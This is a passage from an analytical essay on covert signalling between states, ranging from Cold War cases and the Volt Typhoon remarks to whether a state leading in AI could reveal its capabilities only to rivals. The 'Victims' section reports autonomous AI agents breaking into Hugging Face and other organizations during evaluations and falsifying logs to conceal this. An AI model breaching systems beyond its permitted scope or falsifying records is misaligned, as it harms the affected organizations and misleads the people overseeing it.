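CEPA wants Moscow to know which actions will bring a response but not what the response will be. Iven and colleagues propose specifying the response by announcing that every attack will lead to more aid for Ukraine, and then carrying out the threat. If the attacks are meant to reduce aid, that would reverse the incentive. It would do less to restrain officials who are rewarded just for causing trouble.

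Both proposals require governments to act on evidence they may be unable to publish. That is probably unavoidable, but the false alarms in Belgium show why some governments hesitate. Under a rule that requires a response to every attack, somebody would also have to decide quickly which sightings were attacks.

### Phones and exposure

Leaders have long considered the risk of exposure before choosing covert action. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that this risk is greater where people have good access to communication technology, because witnesses can spread what they see. They tested this on declassified American military and electoral interventions against foreign governments during the Cold War. American leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives in countries with denser communication networks,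 on all five measures of density. The result also held under changes to the statistical model and in placebo tests, which look for the effect where there should be none if the theory is right.

Joseph and Poznansky also illustrate the argument with archival cases. These help because the statistics alone could have other explanations. For example, countries with dense networks tend to be richer and may have police who are better at catching foreign agents.

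They suggest that covert operations in the Cold War style "may well be a thing of the past". This claim goes beyond their data, which end with the Cold War, and Russia's conduct since 2014 is evidence against it. Phones and satellites made the Russian intervention in Ukraine easy to see, but they did not make Moscow admit it. Widespread cameras should deter a leader who needs real secrecy more than one who only needs to avoid admitting the operation. Technology may therefore turn some secret operations into open secrets and prevent others.

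Denying a covert action is a poor substitute for keeping it secret if the leader wants to avoid public anger, because denials seem to calm people much less when the evidence is strong.

### Cover stories

People can also suspect a covert action without direct evidence. If a government wanted a foreign leader gone but did nothing in public, and the leader then fell, observers may guess that the government secretly helped remove him or her. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) calls this the problem of unexplained success. A government can reduce suspicion by taking a public action, such as imposing sanctions, that could plausibly have produced the result.

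For example, suppose observers think there is a 30 percent chance that the government acted covertly, whatever it does in public. (All the numbers here are invented.) They believe the foreign leader will fall with probability 0.1 if the government does nothing, 0.4 if it only imposes sanctions, 0.6 if it only acts covertly and 0.76 if it does both. The leader falls, and no evidence of covert action comes to light.

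| Chance that a covert action would have left evidence | Suspicion without sanctions | Suspicion with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 39% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% |

In the first row, sanctions reduce the chance observers assign to covert action from about two-thirds to well under half. In the second row, observers would have expected to see evidence, so the lack of it already reassures them and the government gains little from a cover story.

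In Joseph and Malis's full model, the leader anticipates these suspicions. An audience wants to reward a scrupulous leader, who would never use covert action, and punish an unscrupulous one, but cannot tell them apart directly. The leader knows whether public action is likely to work, and the audience does not. What happens next depends on how likely a covert action is to be exposed:

- When exposure is very likely, even an unscrupulous leader avoids covert action.
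- When it is moderately likely, an unscrupulous leader sometimes acts covertly but does not bother with a cover story.
- When it is unlikely, the leader sometimes combines covert action with a public measure that he or she privately expects to be useless.

The public measure makes the audience more suspicious at first, because it draws attention to the dispute. It helps only later, if the operation succeeds and stays hidden. It also has to be believable, since an audience that knew the sanctions were useless would see their purpose at once.

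Joseph and Malis's main case is Guatemala in 1954, where the CIA trained 480 Guatemalans to help overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz. They argue that American officials took public measures they considered ineffective to provide an explanation for his fall. Officials may instead have used every means they had, hoping each would help a little. Joseph and Malis answer that the government had considered sanctions and diplomatic isolation in earlier years and rejected them.

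Cuba shows the limits of the method. While the CIA was organizing Cuban exiles in 1960, Eisenhower eliminated Cuba's sugar quota, and he broke off relations in January 1961. His intelligence advisers had privately expected Castro to survive economic pressure through 1960. The landing at the Bay of Pigs failed and the American role became obvious, so there was no success to attribute to the loss of the sugar quota.

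A cover story is meant for voters, allies or neutral governments, and it can mislead them without misleading the rival. But if the rival believes it too, any covert signal is lost.

### The price of reliable silence

Even a covert signal that works can do harm. In his interview with E-International Relations, Carson said that mutual silence encourages interveners, which he described as a moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when protected from the consequences.

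Reliable silence about interventions can make each one safer but still raise the overall risk of a larger war, because it can lead a great power to intervene more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great power would intervene in four wars if exposure were likely, and that each intervention had a 5 percent chance of causing a much larger war. The chance of at least one larger war would be about 19 percent. If reliable silence halved the risk of each intervention but led the power to intervene ten times, that chance would rise to about 22 percent.

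Nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this, because nobody can count the interventions that fear of exposure prevented. Carson adds that an intervener risks covert retaliation by a rival as well as exposure. His book describes how the United States kept quiet for a time about Iran's covert intervention in Iraq during the American occupation. His theory raises the question of whether that silence encouraged Iran, but it is hard to answer from his cases. CEPA similarly claims that each unpunished attack in Europe makes another more likely, though Russia also had more reason to attack as European aid to Ukraine continued.

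### Wars that voters cannot judge

Secrecy also stops voters and legislators from deciding whether a war is worth fighting, because they cannot object to spending, casualties or a widening war they do not know about. In Cambodia, the press report of May 1969 gave Americans a chance to find out, but Congress was still receiving false figures four years later.

Open secrets do less damage because people can at least read about them. Congress ended the Angolan program after the press reported it. But a government that refuses to confirm an operation can also refuse to explain its purpose or cost, which makes the operation hard to debate.

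The best defense of secrecy, and the center of Carson's theory, is that publicity can take away a leader's freedom to stop escalating. Voters have a greater interest in avoiding nuclear war than in holding leaders accountable. The Cuban missile crisis, which Joseph and Malis also discuss, ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which would have been harder for him to do openly.

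Exposure can also weaken the rules it is meant to enforce. Carson and Allison Carnegie found that American leaders avoided publicizing some countries' nuclear programs, including Israel's, because they feared that other states would lose faith in the ban on spreading nuclear weapons and start programs of their own. This danger depends largely on whether the offending state can still reverse what it has done.

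These arguments for secrecy are strongest when the risk of a larger war is real and the secret is temporary, and much weaker when a government mainly wants to avoid losing a vote. A government can also brief legislators in private, which gives them some say without alerting the public in either country. That works only if officials tell the truth and the legislators take an interest.

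## Revealing a military capability in secret

Soviet leaders could learn something about American resolve from the weapons that reached the Afghan rebels, and the weapons remained effective after Soviet intelligence had traced them. Sometimes a government also wants its rival to know what it can do, such as find the rival's submarines or disrupt its computers. Deterrence requires both capability and resolve, the willingness to act. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020) cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will and the rival's belief in them. Because the three are multiplied, no amount of will can deter a rival that sees no capability.

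Capability is harder to signal covertly than resolve, because a rival that discovers a weakness in its own defenses can repair it, while it can do little to reduce another government's resolve. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) calls a capability clandestine if it may stop working once the enemy understands it. For example, a technique for disabling North Korean missiles before launch may stop working if North Korea learns of it and fixes the flaw it exploits, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has heard about it.

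Green and Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but tells nobody, so the machine cannot deter an attack. A government with a clandestine capability can keep it hidden and get no deterrence from it, announce it without proof, in which case the rival may assume the government is bluffing, or demonstrate the capability and risk losing it.

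Hiding a military capability can be dangerous. In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that two governments with hidden strengths may both be too optimistic about winning a war, which makes deterrence more likely to fail.

Rivals can also copy what they have seen. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this danger in an exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. On the podcast, the former NATO official E.J. Herold suggests that China used data stolen from Lockheed Martin to build its J-20 fighter, which he compares to the American F-35. Long replies that it is unclear how much of the sensitive technology the thieves obtained and how much of what they took was just the plane's basic shape.

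### When a state can afford to reveal

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes gain by revealing clandestine capabilities, which most earlier scholars expected them to keep hidden. They expect the choice to depend mainly on whether the state has, or could develop, another way to do the same job, and on how well and how quickly the adversary could respond.

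Suppose, for illustration, that a capability has a military value of 100 and that revealing it would bring a political gain of 20. Let *u* be the share of its military value that nothing else could replace, and *f* the chance that the rival would fix the weakness it exploits in time to matter. The expected loss in military value from revealing the capability is then *u* × *f* × 100, and revealing it is worthwhile if that loss is less than 20.

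| | The rival can fix the weakness easily (*f* = 0.9) | The rival would struggle to fix it (*f* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Little else does the job (*u* = 0.9)** | Expected loss 81: conceal | Expected loss 18: a close call |
| **Other means exist (*u* = 0.2)** | Expected loss 18: a close call | Expected loss 4: reveal |

In the two close cases, a small error can reverse the answer. If the chance of a fix in the top right cell were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the expected loss would be 27 and the state should conceal the capability. Long acknowledges that these cases are mixed, partly because an adversary's response time is hard to estimate.

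Green and Long give an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Washington kept the program secret because it promised a large advantage in war and it would probably have been fairly easy for the Soviets to fix the weaknesses it exploited. Its appearance in East German sources suggests that the secret got out anyway.

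The opposite example is the Reagan administration's response after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The administration published intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing the communications system would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. Green and Long also think that the Soviet Air Defense Forces would have resisted a major overhaul. During the Korean War, by contrast, American officials had kept secret their intercepts of Soviet pilots, which gave them an immediate advantage in combat.

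The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. Long expects a state in a major war simply to use its secret weapons. In a crisis, it might reveal one to make the rival back down, but the rival could then fix the weakness the weapon exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. Revealing a capability in a crisis is therefore useful mainly if the state can make its political gain permanent. In peacetime, revealing a capability can influence what the rival builds over many years.

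Sometimes the sender even wants its rival to respond, because a rival that spends heavily on countering one weapon has less to spend on others. War on the Rocks gives the example of American investment in bombers during the Cold War, which took advantage of the Soviet military's preoccupation with air defense.

### What Moscow learned about its submarines

Green and Long test their theory on American efforts to find Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The early missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to approach the United States. *The Third Battle*, a history of American antisubmarine warfare, describes how the Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones on the seabed. By 1974 it had 22 installations along the American coasts and at narrower passages farther out, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

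Attack submarines could then follow vessels that SOSUS had detected. In March 1978, the American submarine *Batfish* intercepted a Soviet missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea, according to an account on the museum website USS Nautilus. Norwegian intelligence and American satellites had provided warning of the Soviet submarine's departure, and SOSUS had tracked it around the north of Norway.

In the 1960s, the Navy guarded this capability closely. Long says it gave Washington unusually good warning of a major war, which few other sources could provide. American officials also expected that the Soviets could counter it fairly easily once they understood it, for instance by building quieter submarines. The theory predicts concealment under both conditions.

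Moscow learned how vulnerable its submarines were anyway, from the spy John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, and his accomplices. The rival government now knew the secret without the public knowing it, but Washington had not intended this and took some time to work out what had happened.

According to Long, the Soviets then changed their whole missile submarine program, building longer-range missiles and keeping the submarines in protected waters near home, which Western analysts called bastions. *The Third Battle* dates the first submarines with these missiles, the Delta class, to 1973. The missiles could travel at least 3,500 miles, so the submarines no longer had to pass the American listening barriers. Green and Long conclude that Washington had been right to fear exposure, since it took years to recover some of what it had lost.

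It is unclear how much of this change was due to Walker. Longer-range missiles would have appealed to any navy, and Holmes thinks they also let the Soviets follow a longstanding preference for defense. The Soviets also did not respond quite as American officials had feared. They moved their submarines, but for years they did little to make them quieter. As late as 1976, Navy specialists had predicted that the Deltas would be much quieter than earlier submarines, and were embarrassed when the prediction proved wrong.

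#### Showing the Soviets the mountain

By the 1980s, the U.S. Navy was much more open. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) traces the change to intelligence breakthroughs in the late 1970s, including sources in the senior Soviet leadership. The U.S. Navy learned that the Soviet navy planned to spend much of a war guarding its missile submarines. The Americans decided to threaten those submarines in their bastions, and to make sure Soviet commanders knew about the threat while still at peace. Planners called this "perception management".

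American attack submarines moved toward Soviet waters amid wide publicity, and reportedly practiced "sinking" Soviet missile submarines under the Arctic ice. Admirals discussed the Navy's capabilities before Congress. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial power, so that they would think it too high to climb.

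Long attributes this openness to the second condition, since American officials had become confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building truly quiet submarines, however much they learned. *The Third Battle* complicates this explanation, because in 1981 the Navy realized that a new Soviet attack submarine, the Victor III, was quieter than expected. By the middle of the decade, the Soviets had the Akula, which could elude SOSUS. Long's explanation fits Soviet missile submarines better, since they remained louder than the Akula.

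The fading American advantage may have been another reason for openness, since a state gives up less by revealing a capability that will soon lose much of its value. In 1986, Admiral Kinnard McKee, who directed the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, predicted that eventually nobody would be able to find a submarine with anything. If others in the Navy agreed, they had reason to use the advantage politically while it lasted.

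#### Intentions and abilities

Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, announced in January 1986 that American forces would attack Soviet nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) even in a war without nuclear weapons. Many observers thought this was new. In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, Perse (1986) reviewed official statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they had implied the same intention throughout. The Carter administration had sometimes denied it, but Perse thinks the Soviets probably didn't believe the denials.

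The Soviets could therefore learn American intentions fairly easily from public documents, but they needed Walker, or their own encounters at sea, to learn how good the Americans were at finding submarines.

| Route | What Moscow could learn | Did the public know at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements, 1970–1986 | That the Navy probably intended to attack missile submarines | Yes |
| Walker's spy ring | How vulnerable Soviet submarines were | No |
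| Submarine movements toward Soviet waters in the 1980s | That the Navy was prepared to operate there | Yes |
| Reported practice "sinkings" under the ice | That the Navy could threaten particular submarines | Probably little, until reports appeared |

The practice "sinkings" come closest to deliberately revealing a capability in secret. A Soviet captain who realized that an American submarine had stalked him would have had better evidence of the capability than any speech could provide, and no civilian would have witnessed it. But Ford and Rosenberg say only that these exercises reportedly took place.

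Even the Maritime Strategy, the Navy's plan to attack the bastions, may have been partly a bluff. Unclassified assessments of the plan were almost all pessimistic, mainly because sonar works less well in shallow water and Soviet submarines were becoming quieter. Ford and Rosenberg allow that the Navy may never have expected to carry it out. They argue that a bluff could still have worked by playing on what Soviet admirals already feared.

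Long judges the American openness of the 1980s "fairly effective". Soviet exercises came to focus on defending missile submarines, which *The Third Battle* treats as considerable evidence that the Soviets took the threat seriously. But they had begun moving their submarines into bastions in the 1970s, before the publicity started. Bradford Dismukes, who circulated Perse's study, doubted that any announcement would greatly change Soviet plans, because the Soviets had probably taken precautions long before.

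The Navy also had reason to address the American public, because it wanted money for a larger fleet. Ford and Rosenberg describe an effort, begun in 1981, to explain to Congress and the press why the country needed a navy. They reject the view that the strategy was only a sales pitch, because the Navy had first developed it in secret. But officials who needed both to frighten the Soviets and to get money from Congress had little reason to send the message privately.

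### Letting spies find the right things

A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how. Holmes points out that the Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to do something, which is different from the equipment used to do it. A navy might prove that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret.

French intelligence obtained documents, known as the Farewell Dossier, that revealed most of the KGB's efforts to acquire Western technology. Green and Long report that the United States allegedly used the dossier to work out what the Soviets were looking for and to feed them false information about stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. The material probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets that stealth worked, but not enough to help them defeat it. In 1988, the CIA found that Soviet knowledge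 of stealth had helped Moscow anticipate future threats, but the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

A rival may find stolen information more convincing than anything the owner volunteers, because the owner seems to have been trying to hide it. Long notes that when a government knows an adversary is inside its computers, it can use that access to give the adversary a partial view of a capability. This informs the rival government without informing the public. But the method becomes less effective if states use it often, because a rival that suspects some information was planted has reason to distrust everything it steals.

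Governments also find these disclosures difficult to manage. Green and Long say that very few American officials routinely see the full range of secret programs, and those few are very busy. Even in classified war games, participants may have to take a secret weapon's performance on trust, which one American wargamer compared to "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users have never practiced with it in realistic conditions. A state may therefore overestimate a capability that it conceals too well.

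### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more optimistic than Green and Long about revealing secret capabilities in a crisis. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, their report published in December 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses formal models and historical cases to identify three reasons a state might do this: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk when two sides are threatening each other with war, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

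These situations qualify Long's argument without refuting it. A state that may be at war next week has good reason to accept a benefit that lasts only two years. The third situation could also undermine the signal. If weak states are especially likely to reveal secret weapons, a rival may reasonably infer that the sender's ordinary forces are in trouble.

### What an intrusion means

Cyber operations are an extreme case of the problem. Showing a rival how an attack works may make the attack useless, because changing a few lines of code is sometimes enough to fix the software flaw it exploits.

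Losing a capability by revealing it can itself be informative. In January 2020, Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* argued that the Trump administration was publicizing operations against Iran and Russia partly for this reason. Cyber tools are scarce and hard to reuse after publicity, so giving one up is a loss the sender cannot recover, which can show resolve but leaves the sender with one fewer tool. The rival learns that the sender had a capability and was willing to lose it, and has to guess how many others remain.

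Most of the information came from unnamed officials who were probably authorized to talk, which let the administration avoid formally acknowledging the operations. The Obama administration had been more guarded about Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It officially denied involvement, and officials spoke to selected reporters only after the press had begun discussing the operation.

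An intrusion that does no damage is harder to interpret. The intruder may be collecting information, preparing to disrupt the system in a war, or showing the victim that it could do so. The same access can serve all three purposes, and the victim may see only that somebody has broken in.

The choice of target can suggest whether hackers are spying or preparing for sabotage. The Chinese hacking campaign that Western researchers call Salt Typhoon broke into American telecommunications companies and obtained officials' text messages and phone calls, according to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*. That looks like espionage. Another Chinese campaign, known as Volt Typhoon, entered the networks of ports, water utilities and airports. A water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want, so preparation for sabotage is a more plausible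 explanation. Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025) reports that the hackers had caused no disruption and seemed to be positioning themselves for later.

Hackers can deter a war only if the other government finds them or at least hears about them, whereas those planning to sabotage a port during a war need to stay hidden until then. Discovery alone therefore cannot establish that Volt Typhoon was a message, since the hackers may have been trying to stay hidden when they were caught.

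### The meeting in Geneva

In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions to members of the outgoing Biden administration at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the Chinese delegation linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. This startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal group.

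The Journal's article, quoted in security specialist Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, describes the Chinese remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation understood them as a tacit admission.

The Journal's sources declined to be named. Others repeated the story, including SecurityWeek in *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* and Paganini (2025) in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, but they relied on the Journal, so their reports add no evidence. Headlines saying that China "admitted" the attacks overstate the Journal's account. The best-supported version is that several people familiar with the meeting said Chinese officials made remarks that most of the Americans took as an admission.

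If that account is right, the remarks mainly conveyed resolve. The Americans already knew about the intrusions, so they had some idea of what the hackers could do. The Chinese officials added new information about the purpose of the access by connecting it to Taiwan, which gave the Americans reason to think that Beijing might use it in a conflict there. SC Media reports that American officials took the intrusions as an attempt to deter support for Taiwan.

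Green and Long's theory also helps explain why Beijing could acknowledge the intrusions without losing much. They were no longer secret, and the victims would have had trouble responding quickly. A software company can issue a fix in days, but ports and water utilities have many separate owners, and each has to find the intruders and secure its own systems. Herold describes a similar weakness on the podcast, saying that in the United States companies are largely expected to protect themselves and people learn computer security unevenly.

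An official may instead have been complaining about American policy and said more than he intended, or the Americans may have heard an admission because they were already convinced of China's guilt. The remark's vagueness is consistent with a careful signal, which Beijing could have denied later, and with a misunderstanding. The published accounts do not settle which it was.

The message stayed private for about four months. The people who described it to the Journal were probably American, since they knew how most of the delegation had understood it. The Biden administration left office in January 2025, so many of those who heard the remarks would no longer have been responsible for relations with China when the story appeared. Beijing had chosen a private meeting but could not control what the Americans did with the message.

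## Whether an AI leader could inform rivals and not the public

The Americans had already found the hackers in their networks when Chinese officials made their remarks in Geneva, but an AI leader might have to tell a rival about something the rival had not found. An AI leader here is a state, or a company together with its government, whose AI systems are well ahead of its rivals'. Suppose the leader has a system that can find unknown flaws in most of the software that runs power grids, or one that does AI research far faster than people can. It could let rival governments learn enough about the system to change what they do, while keeping it secret from the public at home and abroad.

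The leader might want to deter a rival from attacking. The rival would then need to know that the system is powerful and that the leader is willing to use it. Or the leader might want to persuade the rival to accept limits on AI, in which case the rival would also need to know what the leader will not do.

Carson developed his theory from wars, so applying it to AI is an inference. By analogy with the military cases, the plan has to meet five conditions, and each has both held and failed before:

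| Condition | A case where it held | A case where it failed or is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can observe the capability | American listeners heard Soviet pilots over Korea | American commanders missed most of the Chinese army in 1950 |
| The rival understands the message | American analysts worked out the limits of the Soviet air operation | Nobody can show that Moscow knew what Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert was for |
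| The rival believes it | Soviet leaders expected Washington to stay involved in Afghanistan | Most American officials discounted China's warning in 1950 |
| The rival prefers silence to exposure | Truman's officials left Soviet pilots out of their propaganda | Ukraine exposed Russian soldiers in the Donbas |
| Nobody else reveals it | The Soviet pilots stayed secret until after the armistice | *The New York Times* reported the bombing of Cambodia within two months |

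### How far ahead the hidden models are

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already keep each new model private for months while they test and refine it, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that broadly supports the Trump administration's AI policies, calls such systems "undisclosed models" in *Under the Radar*. It estimates that they were about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026, but gives no method for the estimate.

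These two figures measure different things. A model may stay inside a company for four months and still be only slightly better than what competitors sell.

The best-known examples were also not very secret. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. In 2025 it had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, and people outside the company knew about the result months before they could expect to use the model. A model that nobody outside its company had heard of would be a better example, but such models are hard to find. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to its Mythos 5 model in late June 2026, so the press knew about that one too.

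A two-month lead would give a government very little time to use it. The Soviet air operation in Korea lasted more than two years, long enough for American analysts to study its limits and for both sides to get used to them. An AI leader would have to inform its rivals again with each new model, or hope they assumed its lead had continued.

The lead could grow, though. Anthropic reports that it produced eight times as much production code per staff member in the second quarter of 2026 as it did on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 percent of it. AI Frontiers argues that companies with such tools have a strong reason to keep the best ones to themselves, because selling them would speed up their competitors' research too.

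### Announced and withheld

AI companies have mostly told the public about their most capable models and then let few people use them, which is the reverse of keeping an open secret.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5, a version with reduced abilities in cyber operations, biology and AI research. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it announced publicly in *GPT-6 Astra* that it was starting with a limited set of organizations. The version it released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests. Rivals could also read outside assessments. In May, METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, had added an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its public chart.

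Companies presumably make these announcements partly to attract customers and investors, which a government with a secret weapon doesn't need to do.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreigners, reportedly because users had found ways around the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, and access resumed on 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Foreign governments could infer that American officials took these abilities seriously enough to interrupt a leading company's business for nearly three weeks. The interruption was more convincing evidence of this than a press release, but the public learned of it at the same time as Beijing.

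### What a rival could see

A rival can probably observe a good deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that a single unknown flaw in iPhones or Slack would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. AI Frontiers describes two actual breaches. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

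Spies can also spot large data centers in satellite images. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to build a model and its scores on standard tests, so a rival that can estimate the number of chips can roughly guess how well the resulting model will perform. A lead that came from a better training method would be much harder to detect.

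But the leader cannot safely let spies see too much. Soviet agents could report how well the American underwater microphones worked but couldn't take them home, whereas a spy who copies the files that make up an AI model has stolen the capability itself. AI Frontiers points out that, for a rival slightly behind, an unreleased model is the one most worth stealing.

The leader could instead show the rival some results, for instance by listing flaws in software the rival supplies, without revealing anything about the model that found them. The rival would repair those flaws, but it could not repair every flaw the model might find next. By Green and Long's reasoning about when a rival can respond, a general ability to find flaws should therefore be easier to reveal than a single cyber weapon. They did not apply their argument to such a test, and the test might still give the rival useful hints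 about what to look for.

### Whether the rival would understand

Military officials often find it hard to judge what AI can do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. None of the leaders was confident that they could predict the future of AI or that they knew the best policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, said decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Another expert described the problem as a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information.

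These people had relatively easy access to American companies. A foreign government that relies on stolen documents and satellite photographs will probably understand less.

Even good test results can mislead. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model may fail at a task when it has little time to reason but succeed when it can use more computing power. A rival that steals the results of a test run with little computing power could therefore underestimate the model, while one that sees a demonstration run with a lot of computing power might think the leader can repeat it thousands of times a day.

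The rival also has to work out what the model means for the leader's military power. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told the interviewers that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. A rival could correctly conclude that the leader has a brilliant model but that the leader's armed forces will need years to use it. The rival would then have understood the demonstration without being deterred by it.

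### Whether the rival would believe it

AI companies gain by seeming to be ahead, so a rival has good reason to discount what they say. A private boast deserves even less trust than a public one, because no customer will ever try the product and complain. Data centers are expensive and visible, but they are weak evidence of a secret lead, because companies would build them for commercial reasons anyway.

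Rivals may find stolen evidence more convincing, as Long argued about conventional secrets, but AI could make that evidence less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems could generate elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities. Forged test results and internal messages would be obvious examples. An intelligence service that knew this might distrust everything it stole from an AI leader.

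A test designed by the rival would avoid most of these problems. For example, the rival could hide flaws in its own software and see whether the leader finds them. If the leader does, the rival can be fairly sure that the ability is real, but it learns much less about when the leader would use that ability and nothing about what else the leader has.

### Whether the rival would keep quiet

Truman's officials had reasons to keep quiet about the Soviet pilots, but it is less clear that Beijing would keep quiet about an American AI lead. By publicizing it, China could warn other countries about American domination and encourage Americans who want AI development to slow down. But it would also be telling its own people and investors that it had fallen behind, and it might expose the spies who discovered the lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US,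 China plan AI incident channel*, believes the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. A government in that position would probably rather catch up than publicize the gap.

So the fourth condition may well hold for China. But the leader would also have to consider every other government it told, and any that found out independently. One of them might want to embarrass the leader or use the news in some other way, and each might tell the public first if it expected the others to.

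There is also much less silence to preserve than there was over Korea, because in 2026 the heads of the companies and of both governments talk constantly about the AI race. A private disclosure could give a rival more detail about a particular system, but it could not hide the competition from the public.

### Who else could talk

Several groups would know about an American lead before any rival did. The America First Policy Institute complains that thousands of employees can know about a new model before the government does. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies can voluntarily let the government test a powerful model for up to 30 days before they give it to other partners. The institute notes that this arrangement covers models planned for release. It is unclear whether officials also get access to models still under development. The government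 knows even less about a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

In the military cases, political leaders usually knew first. Nixon and Kissinger knew about the bombing of Cambodia because they had ordered it, and they could decide whom else to tell. With AI, an American president might learn about a company's lead after much of its staff, and perhaps after a foreign intelligence service.

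The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of telling somebody who publishes it, and that they act independently. (These figures are invented.)

| People who know | Secret survives 2 months | 6 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 30% | 9% |

In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to expose a covert intervention, silence stopped being worthwhile once the chance that others would talk reached 75 percent. With 2,000 insiders, the chance would reach that level in about seven months. A company could keep the secret longer by letting only 50 people use the model, but it would then lose much of the benefit of using the model for research.

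Outside evaluators and government testers would add to the number of people who know. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same.

Reporters are good at finding people who will talk. The Geneva remarks stayed private for about four months. In October, three people told Politico that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A draft bill is, however, less sensitive than a secret model.

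#### Victims

A system's actions outside its company can also reveal it. In July 2026, autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they falsified logs to hide what they were doing. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

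Other incidents took longer to come out. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The public learned about some of this up to three months late, but Anthropic may not have known for that whole time. Australia also announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, though it could have treated the breach as an intelligence matter and raised it privately with Washington.

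A victim government may have less freedom to stay silent than Truman did. The pilots over Korea were fighting far from most voters, but people whose health records may have been exposed have a direct claim to know. Rivals also learn something about what the models can do from each public incident, without any signal from the leader.

### Laws that require disclosure

Disclosure laws could help or hinder the plan, depending on who receives the information. California's SB 53 relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One unfinished task it lists is making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

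If a company reports only to the government, officials learn about the lead and can decide what to tell a rival. Requiring the company to report to the public leaves officials much less to reveal in private.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, but several proposals were competing for attention:

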